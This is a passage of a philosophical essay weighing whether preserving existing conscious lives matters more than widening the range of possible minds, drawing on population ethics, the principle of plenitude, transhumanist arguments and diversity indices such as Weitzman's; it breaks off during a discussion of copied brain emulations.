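# Individual conscious lives or a wider range of minds: which matters more?

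## What exactly is being compared?

Philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree about what would make it go well. Some think what matters most is how many kinds of mind come to exist, or could exist. New kinds might include humans with greatly altered brains, animals with new capacities or conscious computer programs. Others think the conscious lives already under way have a value that new minds cannot replace.

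The dispute draws on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It also draws on older arguments about why death is bad, on environmental philosophy and on recent writing about human extinction. A society can often look after the people it has and still welcome new forms of life, so the two sides disagree only when one aim has to give way to the other.

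### The two views

The range view is that widening the range of minds, actual or possible, matters more than preserving existing human populations. The case for it starts from Bostrom's (2003) argument in *Transhumanist Values* that the human "mode of being", meaning the capacities and other general parameters of a human life, takes up a "minute subspace" of what physics permits. Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy, and humans may stand in the same relation to minds whose capacities they lack. Some of the unexplored space may hold extremely valuable ways of living. If so, a future with only humans would lack all of them, however many humans there were and however happy they were. Every human now alive will die in any case, and other humans much like them will follow, but if a kind of mind never exists, nothing similar takes its place.

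That argument needs a further premise, that variety is good in itself. In *Valuing Diversity*, the legal scholar Livermore (2024) defends one version, "heteric welfarism", which holds that a world is better, other things equal, when the experiences in it are more varied. In *Value Theory*, a survey of what philosophers have thought good, Hurka treats as a serious option the similar idea that a world is better when it has many animal species of equal worth. But "other things equal" leaves open how much variety is worth against a human life. Bostrom wants existing humans to have the chance to become "posthuman", with vastly greater capacities than people have now, and he opposes replacing them. The full range view takes premises from these authors and adds its own ranking.

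The preservation view is that when existing conscious lives end, new minds cannot make up for the lost value or the unmet claim to continue. A woman of forty has half-finished plans, people who love her and perhaps another forty years to come. If she dies tonight, she loses those years. Creating a new mind tomorrow, however happy or novel, would benefit that mind but do nothing for her. A defender of this view can agree that the new mind is good, but rejects replaceability, the claim that creating another life at least as good can fully make up for the loss of one.

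"Value or claim" covers two versions of the view, and one can hold without the other. In the first, an existing life has a special kind of value, and losing it makes the world worse. In the second, the living person is owed something, regardless of how good the world is overall. Hurka describes a position of the second type, in which the duty not to destroy life is separate from the duty to promote and preserve it, and stronger. Immanuel Kant's description of rational beings as "ends in themselves", with a dignity above all price, probably belongs here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reads Kant as concerned with how to behave toward such beings, since if each had infinite value, any world containing them would seem to be the best possible.

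### The vocabulary of value and population

Final value, which many authors call "intrinsic value", is the value a thing has for its own sake. Happiness is the usual example. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about, as money does. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. At some point the only answer left is "it just is", and whatever is good in that way has final value.

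Variety can be valuable both instrumentally and for its own sake. Livermore points out an instrumental advantage, which is that a civilisation made up of very different populations might survive a shock that would destroy a uniform one. The range view requires the stronger claim that variety would be worth having even if it improved nobody's chances or mood.

"Final value" is a safer term here than "intrinsic value". The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the value a thing has for its own sake (final value) from the value it has because of its internal properties alone (intrinsic value). A rare stamp may be worth valuing for its own sake, yet its rarity depends on how many other stamps there are. Similarly, how much a mind adds to the range of minds depends on what else exists, so nobody can tell by inspecting that mind alone.

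Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A migraine lowers the sufferer's well-being even if it benefits everyone else. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of. Hurka describes theories that identify it with pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or achievements such as knowledge and friendship. Most of what follows doesn't depend on which theory is correct.

Existing people are alive when a choice is made, and possible people would exist only if someone chose a certain way. When a couple wonder whether to have a child, they are existing people and the child is a possible one. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories that rank outcomes with different populations, the philosopher Greaves also identifies "necessary" people, who exist whichever option the chooser takes. A child due next month does not yet exist in the ordinary sense, but is a necessary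 person in a decision about next year's taxes.

On the total view, an outcome is better the larger the sum of well-being in it, whoever has it. If *N* people have an average well-being of *w*, the outcome's value is *N* × *w*, where a life with well-being below zero is not worth living. Ten billion people at level 5 are therefore a better outcome than one billion at level 40, since 50 billion exceeds 40 billion. An average view ranks outcomes by *w* alone, so it reverses that ranking. Greaves and Ord observe that the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view but matter relatively little on the average view.

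On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Curing a sick girl makes things better because it is better for her, but conceiving a child does not make things better merely because the child will be happy. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

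The total view does not correspond to the range view, nor does the person-affecting view correspond to the preservation view. On the total view, a new kind of mind counts only for its well-being, so novelty has no value in itself. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper on population ethics from the research organisation Forethought, points out that with fixed resources, the total view favours finding whichever life yields the most well-being per unit of resources and copying it as often as possible, which would leave very little variety among minds.

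The person-affecting view limits the ways an outcome can be worse, but does not determine how bad death is for the person who dies. Someone can accept the total view as a ranking of outcomes and still hold that killing is wrong even when it would produce the better outcome. Greaves allows for this, because a theory of which outcomes are better leaves open whether people may do whatever brings about the best one.

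### "More minds" and "preserving humanity"

Each side has a slogan that conflates several aims. One is "more minds". In a world of ten billion humans, doubling the population would increase the number of minds, while curing everyone's chronic pain would improve lives without changing the number. Creating a few thousand minds that sense magnetic fields and reason in ways no human can follow would widen the range of minds that exist but barely change the number. A society could also widen the range of possible minds without creating any, by learning how to make them and keeping both the knowledge and the freedom to use it.

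Livermore notes that "additional" experiences can mean more experiences or more kinds of experience, and he distinguishes both from how good the experiences are. Forethought's draft separates number from variety by comparing two worlds with equal populations. In one, a vast population leads very good lives and hardly any two individuals are alike. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off individual from the varied world, so the copies are, if anything, better off. Someone who still prefers the varied world is responding to its range, unless hidden practical benefits of variety explain the preference.

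The same draft compares the space of possible types to a colour wheel in the dark. Each point on the wheel is a type of life or experience, and each life or experience that comes about lights up its own point and a small area around it. The lit part is the actual range. How to measure the distance between types is a separate problem. The wheel never grows, because whatever is possible was always possible, but the part that someone could still light can grow or shrink. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and such a loss could happen without anyone dying.

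"Preserving humanity" is just as ambiguous. It can mean keeping individuals alive, keeping a population going, or keeping the species in existence. The philosophical paper *'Humanity'* notes that the Cambridge English Dictionary defines humanity as the collective of all living human beings. Scientists, however, declare a species extinct when its last member has died. In 130 years nearly everyone now alive will be dead, but the population may be doing fine. A plague that spared ten thousand people would destroy the population as we know it, but the species would still exist.

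The preservation view is primarily about individuals. Someone who would accept the death of everyone now alive, as long as frozen embryos survived to restart the species, holds a different view, because they care about the species. The difference is easy to miss because threats to the species are ordinarily threats to individuals too.

### The five futures

Saying that one value matters more could mean that the smallest amount of it outweighs any amount of the other, but Hurka finds claims that strong dubious for nearly every pair of goods. It could also mean that one value is greater by some finite ratio, but he points out that the answer then depends on the units. Suppose one new kind of mind is worth two lives. Kinds then seem to matter more, but if lives are counted by the dozen, one unit of lives is worth six kinds. The practical question of which value should usually give way when the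 two conflict avoids this problem. Answering it requires cases of conflict, so this report uses five imagined futures, each beginning with the eight billion people alive now.

| Future | The eight billion | Who comes after |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Live out their lives | Their human descendants |
| Like-for-like replacement | Die painlessly, because someone kills them | As many similar people, and their descendants |
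| Wider replacement | Die painlessly, because someone kills them | As many minds, of many new kinds |
| Addition | Live out their lives | Their human descendants, along with minds of many new kinds |
| Gradual succession | Live out their lives but have no more children | Minds of many new kinds, and no humans |

Like-for-like replacement follows a case that Bostrom described with the six billion people of his day. Some stipulations keep other differences from affecting the comparison. The people are killed without warning, so they feel no fear. Each newcomer has as much well-being as the person it replaces would have had. For example, if the eight billion had forty years left on average, the newcomers live the same total of 320 billion years at the same level of well-being. Later generations match those of Continuation in number and well-being, except in Addition, where the new kinds of minds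 are added to them. The new minds are conscious. In Gradual succession they arrive as the humans die, and nobody forces the humans to stop having children.

Continuation and Like-for-like replacement have the same number of minds, the same well-being and the same kinds of mind, but differ in which individuals go on living. Comparing them therefore nearly isolates the worth of particular lives. The remaining complication is that replacement involves someone killing the existing individuals, which brings in the separate duty not to destroy life. Supposing instead that a burst of radiation from a distant star ends the eight billion lives removes this complication. Any remaining difference between the two cases is then due to the lives themselves.

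Comparing Like-for-like replacement with Wider replacement isolates the value of a wider range of minds. All eight billion people die in both cases, and only the kinds of newcomers differ. One confound remains, because the human species survives in Like-for-like replacement but vanishes in Wider replacement. Making a few million of the newcomers in Wider replacement human would remove it.

In both Wider replacement and Gradual succession, only the new kinds exist in the long run. The two cases differ in how humans disappear, so comparing them isolates the wrong of killing together with the years of life the victims lose (the burst of radiation can separate these two factors). It is also useful to compare Addition with Gradual succession, because new kinds arrive and nobody is killed in either case, but humanity continues only in Addition.

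Comparing Addition with Continuation tests the value of range less clearly, because Addition contains more minds as well as more kinds of mind. A fairer test would compare Addition with a version of Continuation that has as many extra humans as Addition has extra minds.

Even a clean pair may mislead, because the value of range might depend on what accompanies it. Hurka explains G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, on which a combination of things can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. On John Stuart Mill's account of the higher pleasures, for example, reading poetry adds value to a life only when the reader enjoys it. Similarly, range could have a different value in Wider replacement, where the new kinds inherit an Earth without people, than in Addition, where humans are still there to meet them.

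## Why would a wider range of minds be good in itself?

Anyone who prefers Wider replacement to Like-for-like replacement must think that variety among minds has value beyond those minds' well-being. Four arguments might support this view. They start from what humans have yet to discover, the completeness of the world, the growth of complexity, and fairness between species. Most of the people who made these arguments were not trying to show that variety has final value, so we need to check whether each argument supports that conclusion.

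### The discovery argument

Bostrom argues that the human mode of being is a tiny part of what physics permits, and that other parts may contain extremely valuable ways of living. He concludes that humans have a reason to explore those parts by bringing new modes of being into existence.

Bostrom supports the first premise by listing human limits. People live seven or eight decades, while some tortoises live longer. Nobody can visualise a 200-dimensional hypersphere, or read and perfectly remember every book in the Library of Congress. Some animals have sonar or sense magnetic fields, and nothing in principle prevents a mind from perceiving radio signals. The second premise claims only that something very precious may lie beyond these limits. If Beethoven were still alive and healthy, he might be a rigid old grump who talks only about his youth, or he might have reached a maturity that we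 can barely imagine. Bostrom thinks a serious possibility of finding something very precious is itself a reason to explore.

Bostrom argues that humans have reason to care about even very alien posthuman ways of living, because some posthuman values may already be ours, although we have not yet understood them. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are exactly those things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and thought about them as clearly as you could. The doubled "want" matters because an addict wants the drug but may not want to want it. A ten-year-old, for example, may not want to hear string quartets, or wish that she did. But if she would wish it once she knew them properly, quartets are already a value for her. Bostrom concludes that transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, need not favour posthumans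 over humans. They can favour humans by helping them to reach ideals that lie outside the human range.

The theory works less well for ways of living further from our own. The ten-year-old can grow into an adult who loves quartets and still be the same person, but a human who acquired every faculty needed for perfect acquaintance with a very strange way of living might not be. Bostrom raises this doubt himself, and compares it to the Christian idea that souls lose many of their bodily attributes before they enter heaven. If the transformed being is someone else, her wants are poor evidence of what the original person would want. Bostrom replies that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them, as education shows, and that people can value things other than their own survival. That seems right for modest enhancements, but the appeal to "our" values is weakest for the kinds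 of mind that would widen the range most.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a wider range of minds only as a means of finding out which modes of being are best. If the explorers finished and found that one non-human mode of being was better than all the others in every respect, the argument would give no reason to keep the others. If they found instead that humans had happened to start in the best place, it would give no further reason to create new kinds of mind. The explorers also don't need to be numerous or permanent. A thousand minds that try out a way of living for a decade might learn as much about it as a billion that live that way for ever.

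Bostrom's list of values fits this reading. The core value is having the opportunity to explore, and diversity is among the "derivative" values, though he allows that some of these may have independent justifications. He would favour posthuman successors over human ones if the posthumans' lives were more worthwhile, a judgement based on the quality of those lives rather than their novelty.

### The plenitude argument

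A much older line of thought treats variety as part of what makes a world complete. In the *Timaeus*, Plato says that a perfect maker produced a changeable world because he was good, and a good being does not begrudge existence to anything. He therefore made every possible kind of thing. Without mortal creatures, the universe would have been incomplete.

Lovejoy named this idea the "principle of plenitude" in his history of it, *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). He used the name for several claims. One is that every conceivable kind of living thing exists, and a broader one is that no genuine possibility stays unrealised. Both describe the world as it is, and Aristotle rejected them, arguing that a possible thing need never become actual. Lovejoy also included the claim that the world is better the more things it contains. Only this claim could support the range view, because it is about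 value.

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas argued that a single species could not adequately reflect God's goodness, so creation needed many. He added that the goodness of a species is greater than that of an individual, so creating more species adds more to the universe than creating more individuals of one species.

Aquinas's most striking example is in his commentary on the *Sentences*, a medieval theology textbook, where First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* also locates it. Some people had reasoned that because an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. Aquinas agreed that the angel is better when considered alone, but held that two natures are better than one. This is a strong claim. If an angel had a value of 100 and a stone a value of 1 (invented numbers), two angels would total 200, and an angel and a stone 101. For the mixed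 pair to be better, the second nature would have to add more than 99 beyond the stone's own worth.

Four centuries later, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that not all possible things could exist together, so God had to choose among the combinations that could. In his 1697 essay *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, Leibniz describes fitting as great a variety of kinds as possible into the available space and time, and compares this to a game in which a player fills every place on a board by the simplest means.

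In a more familiar line, from *Monadology*, Leibniz writes of obtaining "as much variety as possible, but with the greatest order possible". This gives the argument less support than it seems to. Just before it, he describes a city that looks different from each direction, and by variety he means many points of view on one universe. Ten billion humans in different places would provide plenty of that.

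In Lovejoy's example, a human has many times the perfection of a crocodile. Crocodiles take up matter and space that humans could use, so a world with humans and no crocodiles ought to be better. Leibniz did not draw this conclusion. Lovejoy infers that Leibniz's working theory gave every kind an equal claim to exist, so that the best world is the one with the most kinds, whatever their rank. He admits that Leibniz wavered, and sometimes wrote that things deserve to exist in proportion to their perfection. *Aquinas' conception of the great chain of being* (2011) replies to Lovejoy's account of Aquinas as a thinker who affirms plenitude and then backs away from it.

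Without the theology, the argument is short:

1. A world is better for being more complete.
2. A world is more complete when it contains more of the possible kinds of being.
3. So, other things equal, a world with more kinds of being is better.

The first premise, however, relied on the theology. Aquinas and Leibniz thought that the possible kinds existed as ideas in God's mind, and that a good God had reason to make them real. Someone who doesn't share that belief can still describe a space of possible minds. But nobody designed that space to be filled, the way a publisher designs a stamp album, so they need some other reason to think that anyone ought to fill it.

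Another difficulty is that some possible kinds of mind would live in constant terror, and if completeness is what matters, their absence is a defect. Medieval writers more or less accepted this. Peter Abelard compared the world to a painting that ugly colours make more beautiful, and Aquinas held that a universe without evil would be less good than the actual one, partly because lions could not live without killing asses. A modern defender of completeness will probably want to exclude such minds, and can do so by counting only kinds of mind whose lives are good for them. That restriction is sensible, but the reason for it is concern for well-being, not completeness.

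The argument also applies to stones, because a new mineral is a new nature just as a new mind is. A defender of the range view therefore has to explain why variety among minds matters more than variety among rocks. One possible explanation is that minds differ in what it is like to be them, whereas stones experience nothing.

Lovejoy himself rejected the principle of plenitude. He concluded that the world just happens to contain the range of things it does, and that no rational ground determines how much of what is possible it should include. But he was rejecting plenitude as an explanation of why the world is as it is. People can agree with him and still think that a fuller world would be better.

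On this argument, the value of each of the five futures depends on which kinds of mind it contains, not on how many individuals there are of each kind, so ten thousand humans would represent human nature as well as eight billion do. If the new kinds are the same in all three, Addition ranks above Wider replacement and Gradual succession because only Addition also keeps human nature. Continuation and Like-for-like replacement rank equally.

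### The growth argument

Some futurists value the process that produces new kinds of mind more than having a full set of kinds. In its crudest form, their argument is that matter gave rise to life and life to mind, that complexity and intelligence tend to increase, and that people should help this along by creating new and more complex kinds of mind.

More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes the Principles of Extropy, which first appeared in 1990. "Extropy" is a metaphor for how much intelligence, functional order, vitality and drive for improvement a living or organised system has. One of the principles is perpetual progress, the continual overcoming of limits on individuals, organisations and the species, with no final state of perfection. More sees human nature as one point on an evolutionary pathway and thinks no one owes it allegiance.

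The artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel calls his outlook Cosmism. His *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) discussed an ideal of "Voluntary Joyous Growth", and his later blog essay *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009) presents the three values in its title as the essential ones. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, with enough continuity that the old patterns expand and improve. Joy is the feeling of increasing unity. Goertzel thinks that only choice requires individual minds, so a cosmos without individuals could still have growth and joy.

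The standard objection is that a trend in nature gives nobody a reason to further it. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will eventually boil away the oceans, but nobody thinks people should help heat the Earth. Similarly, even if complexity has increased over the past few billion years, it doesn't follow that more of it would be good.

More and Goertzel can reply that they never relied on the trend. More describes progress as possible and desirable but not inevitable, and he wants growth "in healthy directions", so he must have some standard for which directions are healthy. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) concedes that nobody can prove Cosmism correct by science or mathematics, and that people may adopt it or not. On this reading, growth is a value they propose, and the trend shows at most that growth is achievable. This answers the objection, but it gives anyone who doesn't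 already value growth little reason to do so.

Goertzel offers such people a prediction that today's standard value systems will fail terribly as guides while technology transforms the human world, and that Cosmism will do better. If he is right about the failure, people would need an ethics that works in a world with strange new minds, but an ethics under which they should create very few such minds might work perfectly well.

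A better reply uses the past as evidence. Three billion years ago no organism could enjoy music, keep a promise or prove a theorem. As new kinds of mind evolved, they brought goods that earlier creatures could not have foreseen or missed, so further new kinds may well do the same. This reasoning starts from the judgement that music and promises are good, so it does not infer what ought to happen from what does happen. But it is the discovery argument with historical evidence added, so it still supports range only as a means. That evidence is also mixed, because the nervous systems that made joy possible made agony possible too.

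Growth and a wide range of minds also don't always occur together. A world with a thousand very different kinds of mind that never change would have a wide range but no growth, and *Joy, Growth and Choice* explicitly rejects stasis. A world with one mind that keeps outgrowing itself would have plenty of growth but only one kind of mind at any moment. Its history might include many kinds, so growth could support variety over time, but Goertzel accepts that some old patterns may have to give way to new ones.

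Neither More's values nor Goertzel's would support killing the eight billion to make room. More's principles include self-direction and a parallel respect for others, and Goertzel's third value, choice, means valuing the individuals who choose. Goertzel dedicates his manifesto to the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, who died the year Goertzel finished it, and calls the deaths of such minds "absurd horrors" that Cosmists hope to abolish. Hans Moravec, Daniel Faggella and others also appeal to growth when they argue for artificial successors.

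### The impartiality argument

Believers in plenitude held that every creature exists for its own sake. They were replying to the many European writers who once assumed that the rest of creation existed for human benefit. Lovejoy quotes one of these writers, the French churchman Fénelon, who wanted to keep preserves of ferocious animals so that violent men could fight them instead of one another.

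The modern argument against favouring humans doesn't depend on any view about creation. According to More, transhumanists typically give similar moral status to beings with similar levels of sapience, sentience and personhood, whether they are humans, animals, machine intelligences or aliens. Bostrom likewise rejects "speciesism", and adds that people should start widening their sympathies now, before the human species begins to branch out. The argument goes:

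1. How much a being matters depends on qualities such as sentience and not on its species.
2. New kinds of mind could have those qualities to the same degree as humans.
3. So it is arbitrary to care more about human minds than about new minds that are equally endowed.

The range view also needs the conclusion that a world with both kinds of mind is better than a world with only one, which does not follow from impartiality between the kinds. Let *V*(*h*, *n*) be the value of a world with *h* humans and *n* new minds, all equally capable and equally well off. Impartiality requires that swapping the kinds makes no difference, so *V*(10, 0) = *V*(0, 10). A preference for variety requires that *V*(5, 5) > *V*(10, 0). The total view satisfies the first condition but not the second, because ten equally good lives add up to the same value whoever lives them.

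A stricter form of impartiality conflicts with valuing variety. It requires each mind to add the same amount to a world's value, whatever its kind. Then only the total *h* + *n* matters, and *V*(5, 5) has to equal *V*(10, 0). Suppose a lifeboat has one place left and two equally endowed minds are in the water, one human and the other the last of its kind. Someone who values variety has a reason to save the second. The human could complain that he is being left to drown because he belongs to a common species, which is the sort of reason that impartiality was supposed to rule out.

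The best answer is probably to separate a being's moral status from the value of the outcome. Both swimmers have an equal claim to rescue, but if the second one drowns, the world also loses a kind of mind. That further loss doesn't give the second swimmer a higher status. This position is consistent, but it needs a reason other than impartiality for valuing the kind.

Anyone who accepts impartiality cannot dismiss new minds merely for not being human. Impartiality equally protects existing humans, who in Wider replacement have the same status as the minds that would replace them. It leaves open whether a mind with far greater capacities than ours would have a higher status, since More's standard compares only beings at similar levels. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, deny that partiality to one's own species is arbitrary.

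### The case that remains

The most direct argument that a wider range of minds is good in itself is a milder version of Aquinas's comparison, in which variety had to make up for a stone's great inferiority to an angel. We can replace the stone with a creature as excellent as an angel but different in nature, and compare an angel and this creature with two angels. Both pairs have the same number of beings, of the same individual worth, and we can stipulate that neither pair benefits in practice from its composition. Anyone who still thinks the mixed pair is better is judging that variety is good in itself. Livermore's case of the Copied Colonies relies on a similar judgement.

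A sceptic can say that the judgement reflects our own boredom. We imagine the two worlds as spectators, and a mixed world is more interesting to look at, but nobody is actually looking. This worry is hard to dispel completely. A defender can reply that some people still prefer the mixed world when they keep in mind that it has no spectators. Their preference is then a basic judgement, like the judgement that knowledge is worth having even when it is useless. The four arguments may not persuade people who do not share it.

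Bostrom's discussion of human limits suggests some further support. He remarks that nobody could both break any habit easily and form habits that are hard to break. If valuable capacities can exclude one another in this way, perhaps no single kind of mind could have every good. A world with only one kind would then lack some goods, however well its members fared. This reason for having many kinds of mind would still apply after the explorers had finished their work, when the discovery argument no longer would.

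Perhaps only the goods have final value, though, and a range of minds matters because there is no other way to have them all. Suppose two kinds of mind think in very different ways, but their lives contain exactly the same goods. If a world already has the first kind, would it be better to add minds of the second kind than to add the same number of the first? Someone who says yes values range for its own sake, while someone who says no values the variety of goods and has a reason to welcome a new kind of mind only if it brings a new good. In practice they would usually agree, because a very different mind is likely to have some different goods in its life.

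The four arguments don't show that a wider range of minds matters more than existing lives. Aquinas's claim that the goodness of a species transcends that of its members is the only premise that ranks kinds above individuals, and he based it on the doctrine that form transcends matter. Without that doctrine, the arguments support variety only when other things are equal. They favour Wider replacement over Like-for-like replacement if one of the two is bound to happen, and Addition over a version of Continuation with the same number of extra humans. Existing people lose nothing for the sake of the extra variety in either comparison.

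## How could the range of minds be measured and weighed?

To weigh variety against well-being, we need a way to measure how much variety a world contains and a rate for trading one against the other. Livermore's heteric welfarism addresses the measurement, using arithmetic borrowed from an economist who studied endangered species.

### Experiences, lives or kinds

Livermore argues from a thought experiment about space colonies. An advanced society plans to send out vessels, each of which will orbit a distant star and support about a million people indefinitely. The vessels carry frozen embryos, and robots raise the first generation. Under the Identical Plan, the planners choose a million embryos and split each into identical twins, so that every vessel starts with the same population. Under the Unique Plan, every vessel starts with a different population. The Identical Plan is easier, so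 it produces more colonies and more total well-being, but the colonies remain extremely similar.

Livermore then removes the practical reasons for preferring the Unique Plan. Varied colonies might survive disasters better, so he stipulates that the extra colonies under the Identical Plan more than make up for this. The colonists might also think less of their own projects if they knew about the near-copies, so he stipulates that they know and don't mind. Anyone who still prefers the Unique Plan accepts some loss of well-being for variety, which goes further than preferring a mixed pair to two equally excellent angels. But Livermore doesn't specify how much well-being the Unique Plan gives up, and all the colonists are possible people. The case therefore can't show that variety outweighs anything existing people could lose.

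Livermore calls views on which the variety of experiences matters "heteric", and views on which it doesn't "homic", from the Greek words for "different" and "same". He compares heteric welfarists, who care about how well-being is spread over kinds of experience, to egalitarians, who care about how it is spread over people and can object to inequality even in a society where nobody minds it. On heteric welfarism only experience counts, so a new mineral adds no value, which avoids the plenitude argument's problem with stones. A new species adds value only if its members experience the world in a new way. Livermore thinks the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss for this reason. He also thinks variety gives some reason to favour synthetic organisms or artificial intelligence, if they could have new kinds of experience.

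It matters whether we count experiences or whole lives. Livermore imagines two worlds, each with three people who have three experiences apiece.

| | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Betty | X, Y, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Caleb | X, Z, Z | X, Y, Z |

Each experience occurs three times in each world, so the two worlds are equally varied if we count experiences. If we count lives, Left World is more varied, because it contains three different lives while Right World contains the same life three times. Livermore prefers to count lives, since it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins, whereas Abe's stream of experience is clearly separate from Betty's. Forethought's draft on the Saturation View counts experiences by default.

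A purely human world could contain a huge variety of experiences and lives, so neither is quite the right unit for measuring the range of minds. Someone who cares about new kinds of mind has to group lives into kinds and then say how far apart the kinds are.

### Weitzman's index

Simply counting kinds won't do, because two species of ant would then provide as much variety as an ant and an ape. The economist Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, proposed a measure that starts from the distance between each pair of things in a collection. The distance from one thing to a group is its distance to the nearest member of the group. If *S* is the collection and *V*(*S*) its diversity, then:

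*V*(*S*) = the largest value, over all members *i*, of [*V*(*S* without *i*) + the distance from *i* to *S* without *i*]

Each member of the collection is removed in turn, and its distance to its nearest remaining neighbour is added to the diversity of the members left. The largest of these totals is the collection's diversity. The diversity of each smaller collection is calculated the same way, down to single members, which all have the same starting value.

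In this example, the distances are invented and a single kind scores 0. Humans and cats are 2 apart, octopuses are 6 from both, and a new kind of mind is 9 from all three. A pair scores the distance between its members, so cats and octopuses score 6. Adding humans adds their distance from the nearest member of that pair, the cat, so all three kinds score 6 + 2 = 8. Starting with either of the other pairs also gives 8. The score is 6 + 9 = 15 if the new kind replaces humans and 8 + 9 = 17 if it joins them. The scores below for five futures assume that cats and octopuses survive in each and that only one new kind appears.

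| Futures | Kinds of mind | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation, Like-for-like replacement | Human, cat, octopus | 8 |
| Wider replacement, Gradual succession | New kind, cat, octopus | 15 |
| Addition | Human, cat, octopus, new kind | 17 |

Someone who cares only about range therefore has a reason to add a new kind of mind alongside humans rather than replace them with it. This holds whatever the particular numbers are, because under the formula, including humans always raises a collection's value by at least their distance from the nearest other kind.

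It is a weak reason, though. In the example, losing humans reduces the range by 2 points, because cats are nearby, while adding the new kind increases it by 9. If only range counted, Wider replacement would be much better than Continuation. And if someone created minds very like ours, at a distance of 0.5, human extinction would reduce the range by only 0.5.

Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve*, found the same pattern when he applied the index to the world's fifteen species of crane, using genetic differences as distances. The whooping crane had a single wild flock of about 150 birds. He put its chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years at 35 per cent, and the sandhill crane's at 1 per cent. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill's chances added more than twice as much expected diversity as the same improvement in the whooping crane's, because the whooping crane has several close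 relatives, at least one of them very secure, and the sandhill has none. By this measure, a kind's priority depends less on how much danger it is in than on whether anything similar is likely to survive.

Livermore describes the index more simply. One starts with any member, goes to its nearest neighbour, then to whichever remaining member is nearest to either of those, and so on, adding up the distances. In the example, going from human to cat to octopus to the new kind gives 2 + 6 + 9 = 17, which agrees with Weitzman's formula. But this is because the distances are "ultrametric", meaning that among any three of the kinds, the two largest distances are equal. Distances have this property when they measure how long ago two species shared an ancestor.

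The two methods can disagree when the kinds don't fit on a family tree. Imagine three kinds in a line, with *A* and *B* 2 apart, *B* and *C* 3 apart, and *A* and *C* 5 apart. Livermore's method gives 2 + 3 = 5 wherever it starts. Weitzman's formula gives 7, because it can remove *B* first, which leaves *A* and *C*, worth 5, and then add the 2 between *B* and *A*. The difference could matter for minds, since a new mind might resemble humans in one way and octopuses in another, and so not fit on a family tree.

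The economists Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, object that under Weitzman's general formula an addition can be worth more when the collection is already larger. In the line of three, adding *A* to *B* alone gains 2, but adding *A* to *B* and *C* gains 4, even though *A*'s nearest neighbour is still *B*. They prefer to give each attribute a weight and count it once, however many things have it. A collection with both whales and rhinos, for example, counts "mammal" only once. If the attributes are goods such as music and friendship, their measure also suits someone who values only the variety of goods. The drawback is that it can require many weights, because any group of kinds might share an attribute, and even four kinds form fifteen groups.

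Every version needs a distance between minds, which nobody knows how to measure. Livermore suggests treating a life as a distribution over possible experiences and comparing lives with a symmetrical form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far one distribution departs from another. But in his own example, Abe has experience Z and Betty never does, which makes the divergence between their lives infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure with an upper limit, would avoid this problem. However, a distribution ignores the order of experiences, so a life that goes from misery to joy would count as the same as one with the same experiences in reverse.

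Livermore suggests, more modestly, that rough judgements are good enough for many purposes. Two horses probably have more similar experiences than a horse and a cat, and a horse and a cat more similar ones than a horse and an octopus. That seems right, but this ordering is too weak to support sums like the ones above.

### Numbers and history

If humans count as one kind, the index doesn't change until the last human dies. A disaster that reduced eight billion people to ten thousand would leave the score at 8. Weitzman accepts the general point that losing one of several identical populations loses no diversity. He means diversity alone, and says that a species' other benefits can go into a separate part of the calculation.

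One response is to use a measure that depends on how many minds of each kind there are. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, distinguish variety (how many kinds there are) from disparity (how different they are) and balance (how evenly the members are spread among the kinds). A measure that includes balance changes well before the last member of a kind dies, but it can change in the wrong direction. A common measure of balance is the chance that two minds picked at random are of different kinds. In a world with eight billion humans and two billion minds of a new kind, that chance is 32 per cent. If six billion humans die, it rises to 50 per cent.

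Another response is to treat each individual as a separate member of the collection, which Weitzman allows in principle. Every death would then normally reduce the score a little. But an index of range can depend only on what individuals are like, not on which individuals they are. So in Like-for-like replacement, the score would stay the same if the newcomers were exactly as varied as the people they replace.

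The score also depends on whether we measure variety at one moment or over the whole of history. The figures of 15 and 17 cover only the kinds alive after the change. Over the whole of history, Wider replacement also scores 17, because it includes the humans who lived before the newcomers. Range would then give no reason to keep humanity going, except for the new sorts of human life still to come. Defenders of the range view who want Addition to beat Wider replacement on range alone have to explain why the different kinds should exist at the same time, or at least why none should die out.

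### Copies and near-copies

Counting individuals raises the question of what an exact copy is worth. The physicist Kent (2019) explores this with a thought experiment in *Replication Ethics*. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. There is just time to scan their brains and continue their lives as computer emulations, which Kent assumes are conscious and have lives worth living. We can run Alice's emulated life *N* times, or *N* different people's lives once each.

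The emulations are sealed off from the world, and nobody observes them. Every run of Alice's life is identical, and no Alice learns about the others. If a solitary simulated life seems too bleak to be worth creating, we can imagine copying a whole community instead. Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another.

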